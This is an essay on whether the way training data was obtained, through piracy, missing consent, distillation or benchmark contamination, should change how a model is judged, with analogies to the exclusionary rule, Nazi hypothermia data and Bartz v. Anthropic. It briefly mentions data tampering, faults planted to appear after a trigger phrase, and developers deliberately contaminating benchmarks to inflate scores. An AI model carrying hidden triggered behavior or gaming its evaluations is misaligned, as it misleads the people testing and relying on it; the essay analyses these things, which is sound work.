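# Whether the way training inputs were obtained should change how a model's behavior is judged

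## What is being judged and how origin could matter

Developers train AI models on text, images, code, and the judgments of people who compare one answer with another. Companies have used pirated books and personal data they had no right to collect, and some have been accused of copying rivals' models in violation of the rivals' terms. Test questions also sometimes end up in the training data. People disagree about how this history should affect judgments of the finished model. Some think a model should be judged only by its behavior, and that how its training data was obtained is a legal matter. Others think nobody should expect good behavior from a model built on theft. Both views treat several questions with different answers as if they were one.

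An *acquisition fault* is a wrong in how someone obtained data, such as theft, breach of terms, missing consent or coercion. *Provenance* is the record of where data or a model came from and who has handled it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) compares it to tracking goods through a supply chain. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) describes a model's provenance as the record of how people built, trained and modified it. An acquisition fault is different from a missing record, because a developer can fully document stolen data or lose the receipts for data it paid for.

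### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a network of simple connected units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developers first collect and clean the data, then run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. This second stage, called *pretraining*, produces a *base model*. A language model's only task during pretraining is to predict text, so *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse. Most of the raw material enters during pretraining, so any effect of pirated books or scraped personal records would arise at this stage.

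The next stage is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. These are often demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Many developers then train on human preferences, in steps that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people compare them. A *preference label* records which of two answers a person judged better. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from thousands of these labels to score answers roughly as those people would. The developer then adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the labels. With either method, an acquisition fault at this stage may involve the treatment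 of people as much as the handling of files. The labelers may have worked under coercion, or someone may have leaked their labels.

A developer can also get training inputs from somebody else's model through *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. The teacher's owner may have forbidden this use of the outputs.

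Last, developers test the model, commonly on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in what the model learned from or could see. It can happen by accident, when a web crawl collects the benchmark's files or a blog post that discusses the solutions. Developers can also include test items deliberately to climb a leaderboard, which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists as a common route to contamination.

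The public seldom uses a bare model. Companies add filters, web access and other software to it. For models that act on their own, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding code the harness. A filter can hide a fault that is still in the weights, so it matters whether a tester examined the model itself or the product built around it.

### Three questions about a finished model

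The *trust question* is how likely the model is to behave well in situations where it hasn't yet been observed. Suppose a pharmacy wants a model to answer customers' questions about medicines, and the developer cannot say where the training texts came from. The pharmacist has tried two hundred questions and liked the answers, but now needs to know how likely the model is to answer other questions well.

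The *measurement question* is what a score or an impressive output shows about the model's ability or character. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by giving each some solved examples and a test question, then letting it keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers, though none of these had been in its input. Over 20 benchmarks it averaged 85.17, the best of the four. With every leaked item marked wrong, it averaged 68.55, the worst of the four. The lower figure is not the model's true ability either, because the model could presumably have solved some leaked items unaided, while the strict matching rule would miss any it had seen only in paraphrase. But the original score cannot be taken as a measure of ability, as it would be on a leaderboard, whether or not anybody did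 wrong in obtaining the questions.

The *permission question* is whether it is acceptable to keep, sell, use or build on the model. Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that reads chest X-rays very accurately, and the hospital learns that the vendor copied the training scans without the patients' consent. Further accuracy tests will not settle whether it is acceptable for the hospital to use the model.

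### Two identical models

A thought experiment separates the permission question from the other two. Two developers hold the same library of files, identical to the last byte. One bought the files and the other stole them. Both run the same training program with the same settings, the same random numbers and the same machines. Training is then a function of those inputs:

weights = T(files, settings, random numbers, machines)

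Legal title to the training inputs cannot by itself change a model's behavior, because the record of how they were obtained is not one of those inputs. The same inputs produce the same weights, and models with the same weights respond the same way to every prompt.

In practice, nobody gets such perfect twins. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the training procedure and the computing environment shape a model along with its data. The survey adds that, because most training involves randomness, even someone who knows the whole training recipe can't feasibly check a set of weights against it. This is an obstacle to auditing, but it barely weakens the argument, because two runs by the honest developer would also differ, for reasons unrelated to who paid. Over many runs, the buyer's models and the thief's would show the same spread of behavior.

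The argument also explains a limit of forensic work. An outsider can probe a model for signs that it learned from particular protected data. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), such probes can support a claim that the data was in the training set, but not a claim about whether anyone authorized its use. A probe would give the same result for both twins, even though only one of the developers would be at fault.

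The argument requires the files to be identical. A stolen copy that is missing chapters or has been edited is a different input. Likewise, it is not enough for two models to be similar, as when one is a version of the other retrained on different data. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, study when a copy in this loose sense keeps the trustworthiness of an original whose behavior is known. They define four grades of trustworthiness, and a tester checks each by comparing the copy's behavior with the original's.

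### Why origin can still be evidence

In practice, developers who buy training data rarely end up with the same files as those who steal it. Someone who learns only that a developer stole its data has learned a little about what else may be wrong with the model, because theft tends to occur alongside other problems.

Tampering is the most direct worry. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Risk Atlas*, IBM's catalogue of AI risks, that data may be "unethically collected, manipulated, or falsified" and that using it can lead to undesirable behavior. The twins show that unethical collection alone does not change a model's behavior. Manipulation and falsification do change the files, though, and both are easier when unknown people have handled them, since whoever uploads a pirate archive can alter it first.

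A developer's carelessness can also link how training data was obtained to how a model behaves. Developers would catch copyright and privacy violations during data curation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering harmful content, removing duplicates, taking out dangerous knowledge, and documenting sources as other tasks in that stage. A training set full of material the developer had no right to use suggests that the developer skimped on legal checks and may have neglected these other tasks too. But a developer can take material without permission and still curate it carefully. The inference is about what is likely across many developers, and evidence of how a particular developer curated its data can overturn it.

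Bagehorn and colleagues argue that without a record of how people cleaned, changed or generated the training data, a model's behavior is harder to understand and fix, and nobody can readily tell whether the data represents a new use. But missing records are so common that they are only weak evidence of anything worse. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) recounts that the Data Provenance Initiative, an audit of training datasets, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) observes that developers often conceal their training data for business reasons. If careful developers do this too, missing records are little help in identifying careless ones.

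How data was obtained can also affect how representative and accurate it is. Singh and colleagues note that models trained on unrepresentative or erroneous data carry those defects into use, and people who obtain data wrongfully often take whatever they can get. A leaked file of one company's customer complaints, for example, is a poor sample of customers in general. But Bagehorn and colleagues point out that legal limits on collecting data can also leave a training set poorly representative. A pirate library may well cover more of the world's books than a licensed one, and in this respect a judge of behavior might have reason to prefer the model trained on the pirate library.

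### The genetic fallacy

Reasoning from origin may look like the *genetic fallacy*, the error of dismissing a claim only because of its source. Some logicians also include accepting a claim only because of its source. In the example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a listener decides that a senator's reasons must be bad because she got her idea from a dream. The listener could examine the reasons directly, and the dream has no bearing on whether they are good.

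Reasoning from a belief's origin is not always fallacious. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, considers how reliable the process behind a belief is. If a person with good eyesight saw the cat on the mat in daylight from a few feet away, it is sound to infer that the cat is probably on the mat. It is harder to infer from a belief's origin that the belief is false. A belief formed by consulting a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is not false for that reason, since the toy is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Showing that a source is unreliable removes a reason to hold the belief but gives no reason to think it false. Only a source that is wrong much more often than right, which Klement calls anti-reliable, would give such a reason, and he thinks such sources are rare.

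Most faults in how training data was acquired resemble the eight-ball case. Learning that a developer collected its data haphazardly should make us somewhat less confident in the model, but it does not show that the model is bad. Tampering is closer to the anti-reliable case, because a saboteur chooses the data to produce a failure.

Klement also defends attacks on origin when the argument being attacked itself relies on origin. Much of the trust people place in AI models relies on origin in this way. A developer who calls a model safe because a careful team built it from curated data is arguing from origin, so proof that the data was unlogged or stolen is a fair reply. That proof defeats the developer's argument but does not establish that the model is dangerous.

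The philosopher Maarten Boudry is even more permissive. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, he recalls that Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, a fact the tobacco industry later used to argue against other bans. That argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Most beliefs lack such evidence, so their history is informative. For example, a friend's claim that the CIA has tapped his phone is less credible once we learn that he has persecutory delusions. Boudry also denies that there is a principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes. Without accepting that claim, we can still treat a model's origin as a clue to a fault that would affect its behavior, and set the clue aside when better evidence arrives.

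The permission question is different because the origin is part of what is being judged. Charles Barzun, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, argues that historical origins are properly relevant under at least three models of legal reasoning, including reasoning by authority and reasoning for the sake of integrity. Courts that exclude wrongly obtained evidence, for instance, may do so to deter misconduct, even when the evidence is reliable.

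### When tests make origin redundant

Boudry's proviso about independent evidence has an exact counterpart for models. Origin adds nothing to the trust question once tests reveal everything that origin would predict. With the vertical bar read as "given", the condition is:

P(fault | test results, origin) = P(fault | test results)

Statisticians say that the test results then *screen off* the origin. The following example uses invented numbers to show how close an ordinary test comes to this.

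It can be reasonable to trust an undocumented model less than a well-documented one even when both have passed the same safety test. Suppose hidden faults affect 2% of well-documented models and 20% of undocumented ones, and the test passes 95% of sound models and 40% of faulty ones. Out of 10,000 documented models, 80 of the 200 faulty ones and 9,310 of the 9,800 sound ones would pass, so about 0.9% of the passing models would be faulty. Out of 10,000 undocumented models, 800 of the 2,000 faulty ones and 7,600 of the 8,000 sound ones would pass, so about 9.5% of the passing models would be faulty.

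Now let the test improve until only 1% of faulty models pass.

| Chance of a hidden fault (invented numbers) | Well-documented model | Undocumented model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 2% | 20% |
| After a pass, if 40% of faulty models pass | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| After a pass, if 1% of faulty models pass | 0.02% | 0.26% |

The gap in the probability of being faulty shrinks from almost nine percentage points to about a quarter of a point. The undocumented model is still about twelve times as likely to be faulty, and only a test that no faulty model could pass would close the gap entirely. The operator of a power grid should perhaps take the remaining difference into account, but someone choosing a model to suggest recipes can ignore it.

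Origin also affects how to interpret a failure. Under the weaker test, a model that fails has about a 20% chance of being faulty if it is documented and a 75% chance if it is not. The figure for documented models is lower because most of those that fail are sound and failed by chance.

These results depend on the starting fault rates, which are what people would mainly dispute. If secrecy is so common that only 4% of undocumented models are faulty, an undocumented model that passes the weaker test has a 1.7% risk of being faulty, close to the documented model's 0.9%.

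Real tests probably fall well short of the ideal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests before release and worse in real conditions. Some faults are also planted to escape notice, such as a response that appears only after a particular phrase. Knowing where the training data came from can help by suggesting what to test. A developer who learns that the training records came from a single region can try the model on records from elsewhere. After enough such trials, knowing the region no longer helps the developer judge the model.

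The arithmetic is also correct only if the test works equally well on both kinds of model, and contamination breaks that assumption. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 90% of faulty undocumented models pass the weaker test because their training data included its answers. Of the 9,400 undocumented models that pass, 1,800 are then faulty. An undocumented model that passes therefore has a 19% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before the test.

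## Courts and medicine: evidence obtained by wrongdoing

Many of the arguments about AI training data come from two older disputes. One is over whether American criminal courts should use evidence that police obtained illegally, and the other is over whether medical researchers should use measurements that Nazi doctors took from prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp. In both disputes some of the material may well be accurate, so anyone who wants to reject it needs a reason besides doubt about its truth.

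### The exclusionary rule

The *exclusionary rule* stops prosecutors from using evidence that officials obtained by violating a defendant's constitutional rights. It plainly covers papers or drugs that police seize in an unlawful search. It is less obvious whether it should also cover everything investigators later learn from those items.

In *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government could use knowledge it had gained from an illegal seizure. Federal officials arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father at their homes and, while holding them, took every book and paper from the family company's office without any legal authority. A judge ordered the originals returned, but the government had already copied the papers. It used what it had learned from them to draft a new indictment and subpoena the originals. When the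 company refused to produce them, the trial court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick jailed until he complied.

The government conceded that the raid was an outrage but argued that the Constitution protected only the physical papers, not the knowledge gained from them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that this would reduce the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, to "a form of words". He wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all". The facts do not become "sacred and inaccessible", he added, since the government may still prove them if it learns them from an independent source. He also noted that the knowledge had not come through "the wrongful act of a stranger", because the government had planned the raid or at least approved it afterward. The opinion therefore leaves open what an innocent party may do with the proceeds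 of someone else's wrongdoing.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the extended rule its familiar name in *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a tax-fraud case involving illegal wiretaps. A lower court had excluded only the intercepted conversations, leaving prosecutors free to use any leads from them. Justice Felix Frankfurter, applying a wiretapping statute rather than the Constitution, held that this would largely defeat the purpose of the ban. Defendants who prove that the wiretapping took place must have a chance to show that a substantial part of the case against them was "a fruit of the poisonous tree". The government can answer that its proof had an independent origin. The phrase is now used well beyond wiretapping, including in a proposal to apply it to lines of AI models, but Frankfurter thought that any request to exclude relevant evidence starts out "heavily handicapped" and needs an overriding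 public policy to justify it.

### Three limits on the rule

Courts later worked out when the taint ends. Under the *independent source* doctrine, prosecutors may use evidence that police also obtained lawfully, without help from the violation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse and saw burlap-wrapped bales. They left the bales there, applied for a warrant without mentioning the break-in, and returned about eight hours after the first entry to seize 270 bales of marijuana. The Court held, by four votes to three, that the bales could be admissible. A judge must determine whether what the agents saw inside prompted them to seek the warrant, and whether any of that information was presented to the magistrate and influenced the decision to issue it. Because the trial court had never explicitly found that the agents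 would have sought a warrant anyway, the Supreme Court sent the case back for a finding on that question.

The defendants objected that police would now break in first to check whether a warrant was worth the trouble. The majority thought this would be foolish, because an officer with good grounds for a warrant would risk losing all the evidence by entering early. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, wanted some verifiable fact, such as a warrant application made before the break-in, to show that the illegal search had no effect on the later one. His worry seems reasonable, because agents can easily say afterward that they would have applied anyway, and that is hard to disprove. The majority answered that judges need not believe implausible assurances.

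*Inevitable discovery* goes further and admits evidence that police did not find lawfully but would have. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Williams* (1984) concerned the murder of a ten-year-old girl in Iowa. Police had promised the suspect's lawyer not to question him during a long drive, but a detective appealed to him to let the parents give their child a Christian burial, and the suspect led the officers to her body. Some 200 volunteers had been searching for her that day. When the suspect began to cooperate, the organizers called off the search, with one team two and a half miles from the body. A witness estimated that the search would have taken another three to five hours to find it.

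The prosecution has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that lawful means would have turned up the same thing. Prosecutors may be tempted to offer a convenient account of what might have happened, but in *Nix* a good deal of evidence supported the account. The organizer had divided maps of two counties into a grid for the search teams and had already obtained a map of the next county, where the body lay. Holmes had written in *Silverthorne* that a company's rights deserve protection even if officials "might have" got the same result lawfully. The two opinions are arguably compatible, because the lawful search in *Nix* was already under way.

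Under both doctrines, courts compare the prosecution's position with the one it would have held if nobody had broken the law. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Nix* that police should end up in the same position, not a worse one, so it refused to require proof that the detective had acted in good faith.

*Attenuation* applies where the violation helped produce the evidence but the connection has become weak. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), Chicago detectives broke into Richard Brown's apartment, waited for him, and arrested him at gunpoint without a warrant or probable cause. At the station they read him the *Miranda* warnings about his right to silence and a lawyer, and within two hours of the arrest he made a statement implicating himself in a murder. The Illinois courts thought the warnings had broken the link with the illegal arrest, but the Supreme Court disagreed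 and ruled the statement inadmissible. It told judges to consider how much time had passed, what had happened in between, and above all how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. It contrasted Brown with Wong Sun, a defendant in an earlier case whose confession was admissible because he had gone home after an unlawful arrest and returned voluntarily several days later to confess.

When courts assess how closely a confession is connected to an illegal arrest, they also weigh how flagrant the police misconduct was, even though flagrancy doesn't affect the causal connection. Two suspects could confess after the same interval and in the same circumstances, one following an honest mistake about a warrant and the other following a deliberate fishing expedition, and the causal chain would be equally short. Judges weigh flagrancy because they want to deter misconduct, and deliberate misconduct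 is the easiest kind to deter. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, a guide for California prosecutors, advises that courts will almost always treat evidence as tainted if officers broke the law intentionally or recklessly to get it. Justice Lewis Powell, concurring in part in *Brown*, saw little to deter when officers rely in good faith on a warrant that a court later invalidates, and in those cases he would usually have admitted a voluntary statement given after proper warnings.

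### Drugs and confessions

The marijuana in the Boston warehouse was real whether agents saw it illegally or seized it with a warrant, so excluding it would have made the trial less accurate about what the defendants did. Benjamin Cardozo described this drawback in 1926 when he wrote, "The criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered," a line the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Nix*.

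A coerced confession is different because the pressure that makes a suspect talk can also determine what he says. An innocent person may confess to make the questioning stop. This unreliability is a reason for courts to exclude coerced confessions, but it alone would not justify excluding one that other evidence shows to be true.

American courts do not do this, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961) shows. Connecticut police questioned a man named Rogers about a fatal shooting during a liquor-store robbery. Ballistic tests tended to link the killing to a revolver he was carrying when they arrested him for something else. After six hours of denials, a police chief pretended to phone officers and tell them to be ready to bring in Rogers's wife, who Rogers said had arthritis. About an hour later, the chief indicated he was about to have her taken into custody, and Rogers confessed.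 The trial judge admitted the confession partly because, in the judge's view, the trick "had no tendency to produce a confession" that was untrue.

Frankfurter, again writing for the Court, held that the judge had applied the wrong test. The judge should have decided whether the police had overborne Rogers's will, "with complete disregard" of whether his confession was true. Frankfurter explained that the rule against coerced confessions exists because the state must prove guilt with evidence it has gathered freely and may not force the proof out of the accused. He acknowledged that coerced confessions are sometimes false but denied that this was the basis for the rule. He noted that the Court had overturned convictions in many earlier cases even though independent evidence left little doubt that the confession was true. The Court did not itself decide whether Rogers's confession was involuntary,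 and it allowed Connecticut to retry him under the right standard.

### What happened at Dachau

The medical dispute goes back to German pilots who were shot down over the North Sea and died from the cold, sometimes after rescuers had pulled them out of the water. The air force wanted to know how long pilots could survive and how best to revive them. In August 1942, the doctors Holzlöhner, Rascher and Finke began immersing prisoners at Dachau in a tub of icy water, according to *Hypothermia experiments*, a text from the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, Bavaria's state history institute.

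*Nazi Hypothermia Research*, Pozos's chapter in a textbook of military medical ethics, describes how doctors immersed prisoners, some in flying gear and others naked, in a tank two meters on each side that held water at roughly 2 to 12°C. The doctors recorded body temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as the prisoners cooled, then tried to warm them with methods that included hot baths, blankets, massage, and women they forced to lie against the victims. Prisoners obeyed because refusal meant immediate death. An American army report counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths, but Rascher's assistant spoke of 280 to 300 subjects, of whom 80 to 90 died. The Bavarian institute's figure is close to 90 deaths. Pozos doubts that anyone will ever know how many people died.

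The doctors reported that body temperature keeps falling after a person leaves the water, which would explain the deaths on board rescue ships. They found that hot baths reversed the fall most effectively. Much of this was already known. A Russian scientist had reported in 1894 that rapid rewarming helped animals, and German researchers had rediscovered this in guinea pigs. Pozos thinks researchers could have learned most of the rest by cooling volunteers only two or three degrees, at no risk to their lives.

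After the war, American scientists had no other measurements of how people respond to immersion in cold water. They compared the Dachau cooling curves with records of American pilots rescued from the sea, and the nonfatal part of the curves matched the records. In the 1950s, before surgeons had a safe heart-lung machine, people who wanted to cool patients during heart operations were also interested in the data. Pozos lists many later papers on temperature regulation and the heart that cite the data.

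### Was the data any good?

The Americans who first assessed the data were inconsistent about its value. Leo Alexander, the army doctor who wrote the report, at first wanted American air-sea rescue services to adopt the rewarming method immediately. He later concluded that the results were unreliable, according to the American television program NOVA. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who evaluated the data for the Nuremberg trials, wrote that the experiments had added nothing significant to medical knowledge, but in a 1954 letter he credited them with "some very worthwhile results".

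Most of the later argument was about ethics until Berger (1990) reviewed the experiments in *Nazi Science*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and found critical shortcomings in their scientific content and credibility. Berger urged readers not to accept the results without first examining the methods and conclusions. According to Pozos, Berger thought that the design was poor, the data were shoddy, and Rascher was a murderer whose work nobody could trust. If Berger is right, much of the ethical dilemma disappears, because the experiments produced little worth using.

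Pozos, himself a party to the dispute, disagrees. Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, report that he once used the data and argued for its use, began to have doubts by 1987, and decided in 1992 that researchers should not cite it, though it should stay available to them. He responds to Berger on the data's quality by arguing that Holzlöhner and Finke were trained scientists, that the doctors presented the results to military colleagues who needed accurate answers, and that small samples without statistical tests were normal in 1942.

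These replies are weaker than they look. Military doctors' interest shows that they believed the results, not that the results were correct. Pozos himself says that Rascher ran the experiments alone from October until the following May, so his colleagues' training is a reason to trust only the earlier work. Later experiments on volunteers provide better support. They confirmed that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone, and that modest amounts of alcohol do not change how fast people cool. But the volunteers never got as cold as the prisoners, so these experiments cannot confirm what the Dachau doctors reported about people nearing death.

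The researchers who repeated the body-heat experiment still called the Dachau results invalid, in part because the prisoners were emaciated. Starving them damaged the data directly, since emaciated people cool faster and their results are a bad guide to the survival of a well-fed pilot. *Nazi science* (1991), a critical letter, quotes the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s much broader position that experiments which violate human standards so grossly are "not to be trusted at all". That goes too far, since cruelty does not change the reading on a thermometer. Starvation and a dishonest investigator can spoil a study, and a reviewer can look for signs of both.

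### Using data that is sound

Farahani and Janhonen grant for the sake of argument that some Nazi data is accurate and medically valuable. The main argument for using it is that the harm is already done, and discarding the data would only add the suffering of patients it could have helped. They report that the bioethicist Arthur Caplan would allow its use to save lives, provided that users clearly condemn how Nazi doctors got it. *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, an article about moral objections to vaccines, argues that benefiting from past unethical research is required, not just permitted, when the benefits are valuable enough. It also argues that a causal link to an earlier wrong does not make present research wrong.

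Some defenders of using the data add that numbers are morally neutral. Farahani and Janhonen answer that critics object to the act of using the numbers, so the neutrality of the numbers is irrelevant. They are also wary of the idea that using the data gives meaning to the victims' deaths, because this idea measures the victims' lives by their usefulness to research, much as the experimenters did.

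Critics of using such data worry that if medicine benefits from atrocities once enough time has passed, later researchers may conclude that a good enough result will eventually excuse the method. Followers of Kant object that the experimenters treated people as mere means, and that a scientist who uses the records today uses the same people again, still without their consent.

### Four reasons to care how material was obtained

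People in both disputes appeal to the *reliability* of the material, the *deterrence* of future wrongs, the *integrity* of the institution that uses the material, and the *claims of those wronged*. They often treat these four considerations as one, although each applies to a different range of cases.

Of these reasons, only reliability bears on the trust and measurement questions. It explains much of the suspicion of forced confessions and of measurements from starving prisoners, but it gives no reason to exclude the bales in the warehouse. Once experiments on volunteers confirm a Dachau finding, doubts about Rascher no longer affect whether to believe it. But *Rogers* shows that a court may have to exclude evidence even after it has been confirmed. Deterrence, integrity and the claims of those wronged all bear on permission to use material, and they can apply even when everyone knows the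 material is accurate.

Deterrence works by taking away the reward for wrongdoing. In a criminal case, the police want a conviction and the court can exclude evidence they need for it, which gives them a reason to obtain evidence lawfully. But the effect depends on what officers know and intend. The Court reasoned in *Nix* that an officer can rarely calculate in advance whether evidence would have been found anyway, and Powell doubted that exclusion could deter an honest mistake.

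The deterrent effect weakens when the user is not the wrongdoer. The SS killed Rascher in April 1945, so a journal's policy cannot deter him, but it can still deter others who hope for the same rewards. Rascher wanted an academic career and offered his secret research as a thesis to one German university after another. The prospect of publication or a post might tempt someone like him, and universities and journals would remove that prospect if they consistently refused such work. The argument is therefore strongest where the wrongdoer expects someone else to buy, publish or reward the results, and much weaker where an outsider finds old material whose makers never had such a user in mind.

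Integrity is harder to define. In *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court lists it beside deterrence as a purpose of the exclusionary rule, served by keeping unconstitutionally obtained evidence out of court. The idea is easy to accept when police search a house so that prosecutors can use what they find, because the court belongs to the same government and would be finishing what the police began. But the Court concedes that the rule has never barred such evidence from all proceedings or against all persons, which suggests that courts treat integrity as one of several interests to weigh.

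A doctor today who uses a Dachau finding to save a fisherman pulled from the sea did not cause any of the deaths and belongs to no institution that ordered them. Anyone who calls her complicit has to explain what connects her to the crime. Farahani and Janhonen draw on Thomas Aquinas's nine forms of complicity, which include flattery and the failure to denounce. They argue that using the data in effect endorses the research as a whole, including its methods, even if nobody intends it. The doctor can answer the charge of silence by condemning the experiments. It is less clear that using the data endorses them at all. Berger's article set out the Dachau data at length to discredit it, and it would be strange to call that flattery, although the 1991 letter did describe its publication as offensive.

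Catholic ethics grades guilt by how remote a person is from the evil act. Farahani and Janhonen suggest that a patient who benefits from the data is remote enough to be blameless, while a researcher who knowingly selects it cooperates actively. This matches the common feeling that the two differ, but it doesn't explain how anyone can cooperate with an act that ended decades ago. Complicity seems most convincing when the user belongs to the same enterprise as the wrongdoer, carries out the plan behind the wrong, or encourages someone to repeat it. The air force doctors who applied the results in 1942 were complicit on the first two grounds. The doctor with the fisherman is not complicit unless her example encourages others to repeat the wrong, in which case the objection is about deterrence.

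The claims of those wronged do not depend on who uses the material or on whether refusing it would prevent further wrongdoing. The exclusionary rule does little to meet them. *Brown* quotes an earlier opinion that the rule exists "to prevent, not to repair", and if police illegally search a person's home and find nothing, that person gets nothing from the rule. These claims are more central in the Dachau case. Farahani and Janhonen describe a proposal by a philosopher named Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's own life. The experimenters took that control away, and Quinn would restore some of it by giving control over the data to the victims, or to relatives and others acting for them.

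People with a claim to control the data may consent to its use or refuse it, and they may disagree with one another. Pozos reports that relatives of Dachau prisoners fear that continued use expresses support for Nazi ideas, and that they also resent attacks on the data's validity. A small number of survivors consider its use permissible. Most of the people with the best claim to decide are dead. Farahani and Janhonen propose that an institute under UNESCO hold all such data and release it only for serious medical purposes, with the approval of a board of victims' representatives, doctors and ethicists. Someone would still have to choose those representatives, and the board could consent on the victims' behalf even if a relative wanted the records left alone.

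## Pirated books: Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books to train its language model, Claude. Anthropic had obtained many titles twice, first from pirate sites and later by buying printed copies. This is about the closest real case to the two developers with identical files, except that here one company both pirated and bought the books. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated the pirated and purchased copies very differently in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025).

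### How Anthropic built its library

In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), which the *Order on Class Certification* in the same case describes as a copy of a pirate site that the FBI shut down. Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from the start but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called a "legal/practice/business slog".

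Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, formerly of Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses and let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of printed books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic switched to buying books before the authors sued, which is some evidence that legal risk can deter AI developers.

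Anthropic put everything into one central library that it meant to keep "forever". Engineers picked sets of books from it for training and tested how the number and choice of books affected the results. Before training, they removed headers and page numbers and converted the text into numbers. A pirated and a purchased copy of the same novel would presumably have been much alike after this processing, apart from occasional scanning errors.

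### What Alsup decided

American copyright law permits some unauthorized copying as *fair use*. Judges weigh four factors, and Alsup applied them separately to the copies made for training, the scans of purchased books, and the pirated library.

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
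| Nature of the original work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favors fair use | Favors fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market for the original | Favors fair use | Neutral | Against |

Alsup considered training highly *transformative*, meaning that it used the books for a new purpose instead of replacing them. The authors objected that Anthropic was exploiting their creative expression. He answered that nobody can charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also feared that training would lead to a flood of competing works. Alsup assumed it would, but he compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. He said copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

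This part of the ruling depended on what reached Claude's users. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone infringing text. Alsup assumed that the underlying models had memorized books almost word for word, but Anthropic's filters kept that text from the public. He therefore judged the product with its filters on, and said the authors could bring a different case if infringing text ever reached users.

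Scanning a book copies it, so the scans needed their own justification. Alsup found them justified because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. The number of copies didn't grow, and Anthropic didn't share the scans with outsiders.

Anthropic defended the pirated library as a step toward training, and argued that the library was therefore fair use if the training was. Alsup disagreed, noting that Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, and that hundreds of engineers could copy them for other purposes. He concluded that building a general-purpose library was a separate use, and that each pirated copy replaced a purchase. Anthropic's side had said at the hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want. Buying a book later did not excuse the theft, though it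 might affect the damages.

Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even by training on the copy immediately and then deleting it. He said he did not need that rule to decide the case. Unless other judges adopt it, a developer who downloads a pirated book, trains on it and promptly deletes it may owe nothing for the download.

For purposes of the motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith. Alsup wrote that he did not base his decision on this, because fair use depends on what people do with a work, not on what they intend. Under *Brown v. Illinois*, by contrast, a court is more likely to exclude evidence if the police misconduct was flagrant. Bad faith in *Bartz* could have made the infringement willful and so increased the damages, but it did not affect whether Anthropic could use the models it had trained.

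### Nothing about Claude's behavior

Alsup did not base any of his conclusions on a finding that pirated books had made a model less safe or less accurate. Anthropic had tested how different subsets of pirated and purchased books affected training, but he did not need to consider the results. The plaintiffs themselves argued that Anthropic chose their books because good writing made better models, and Alsup accepted this.

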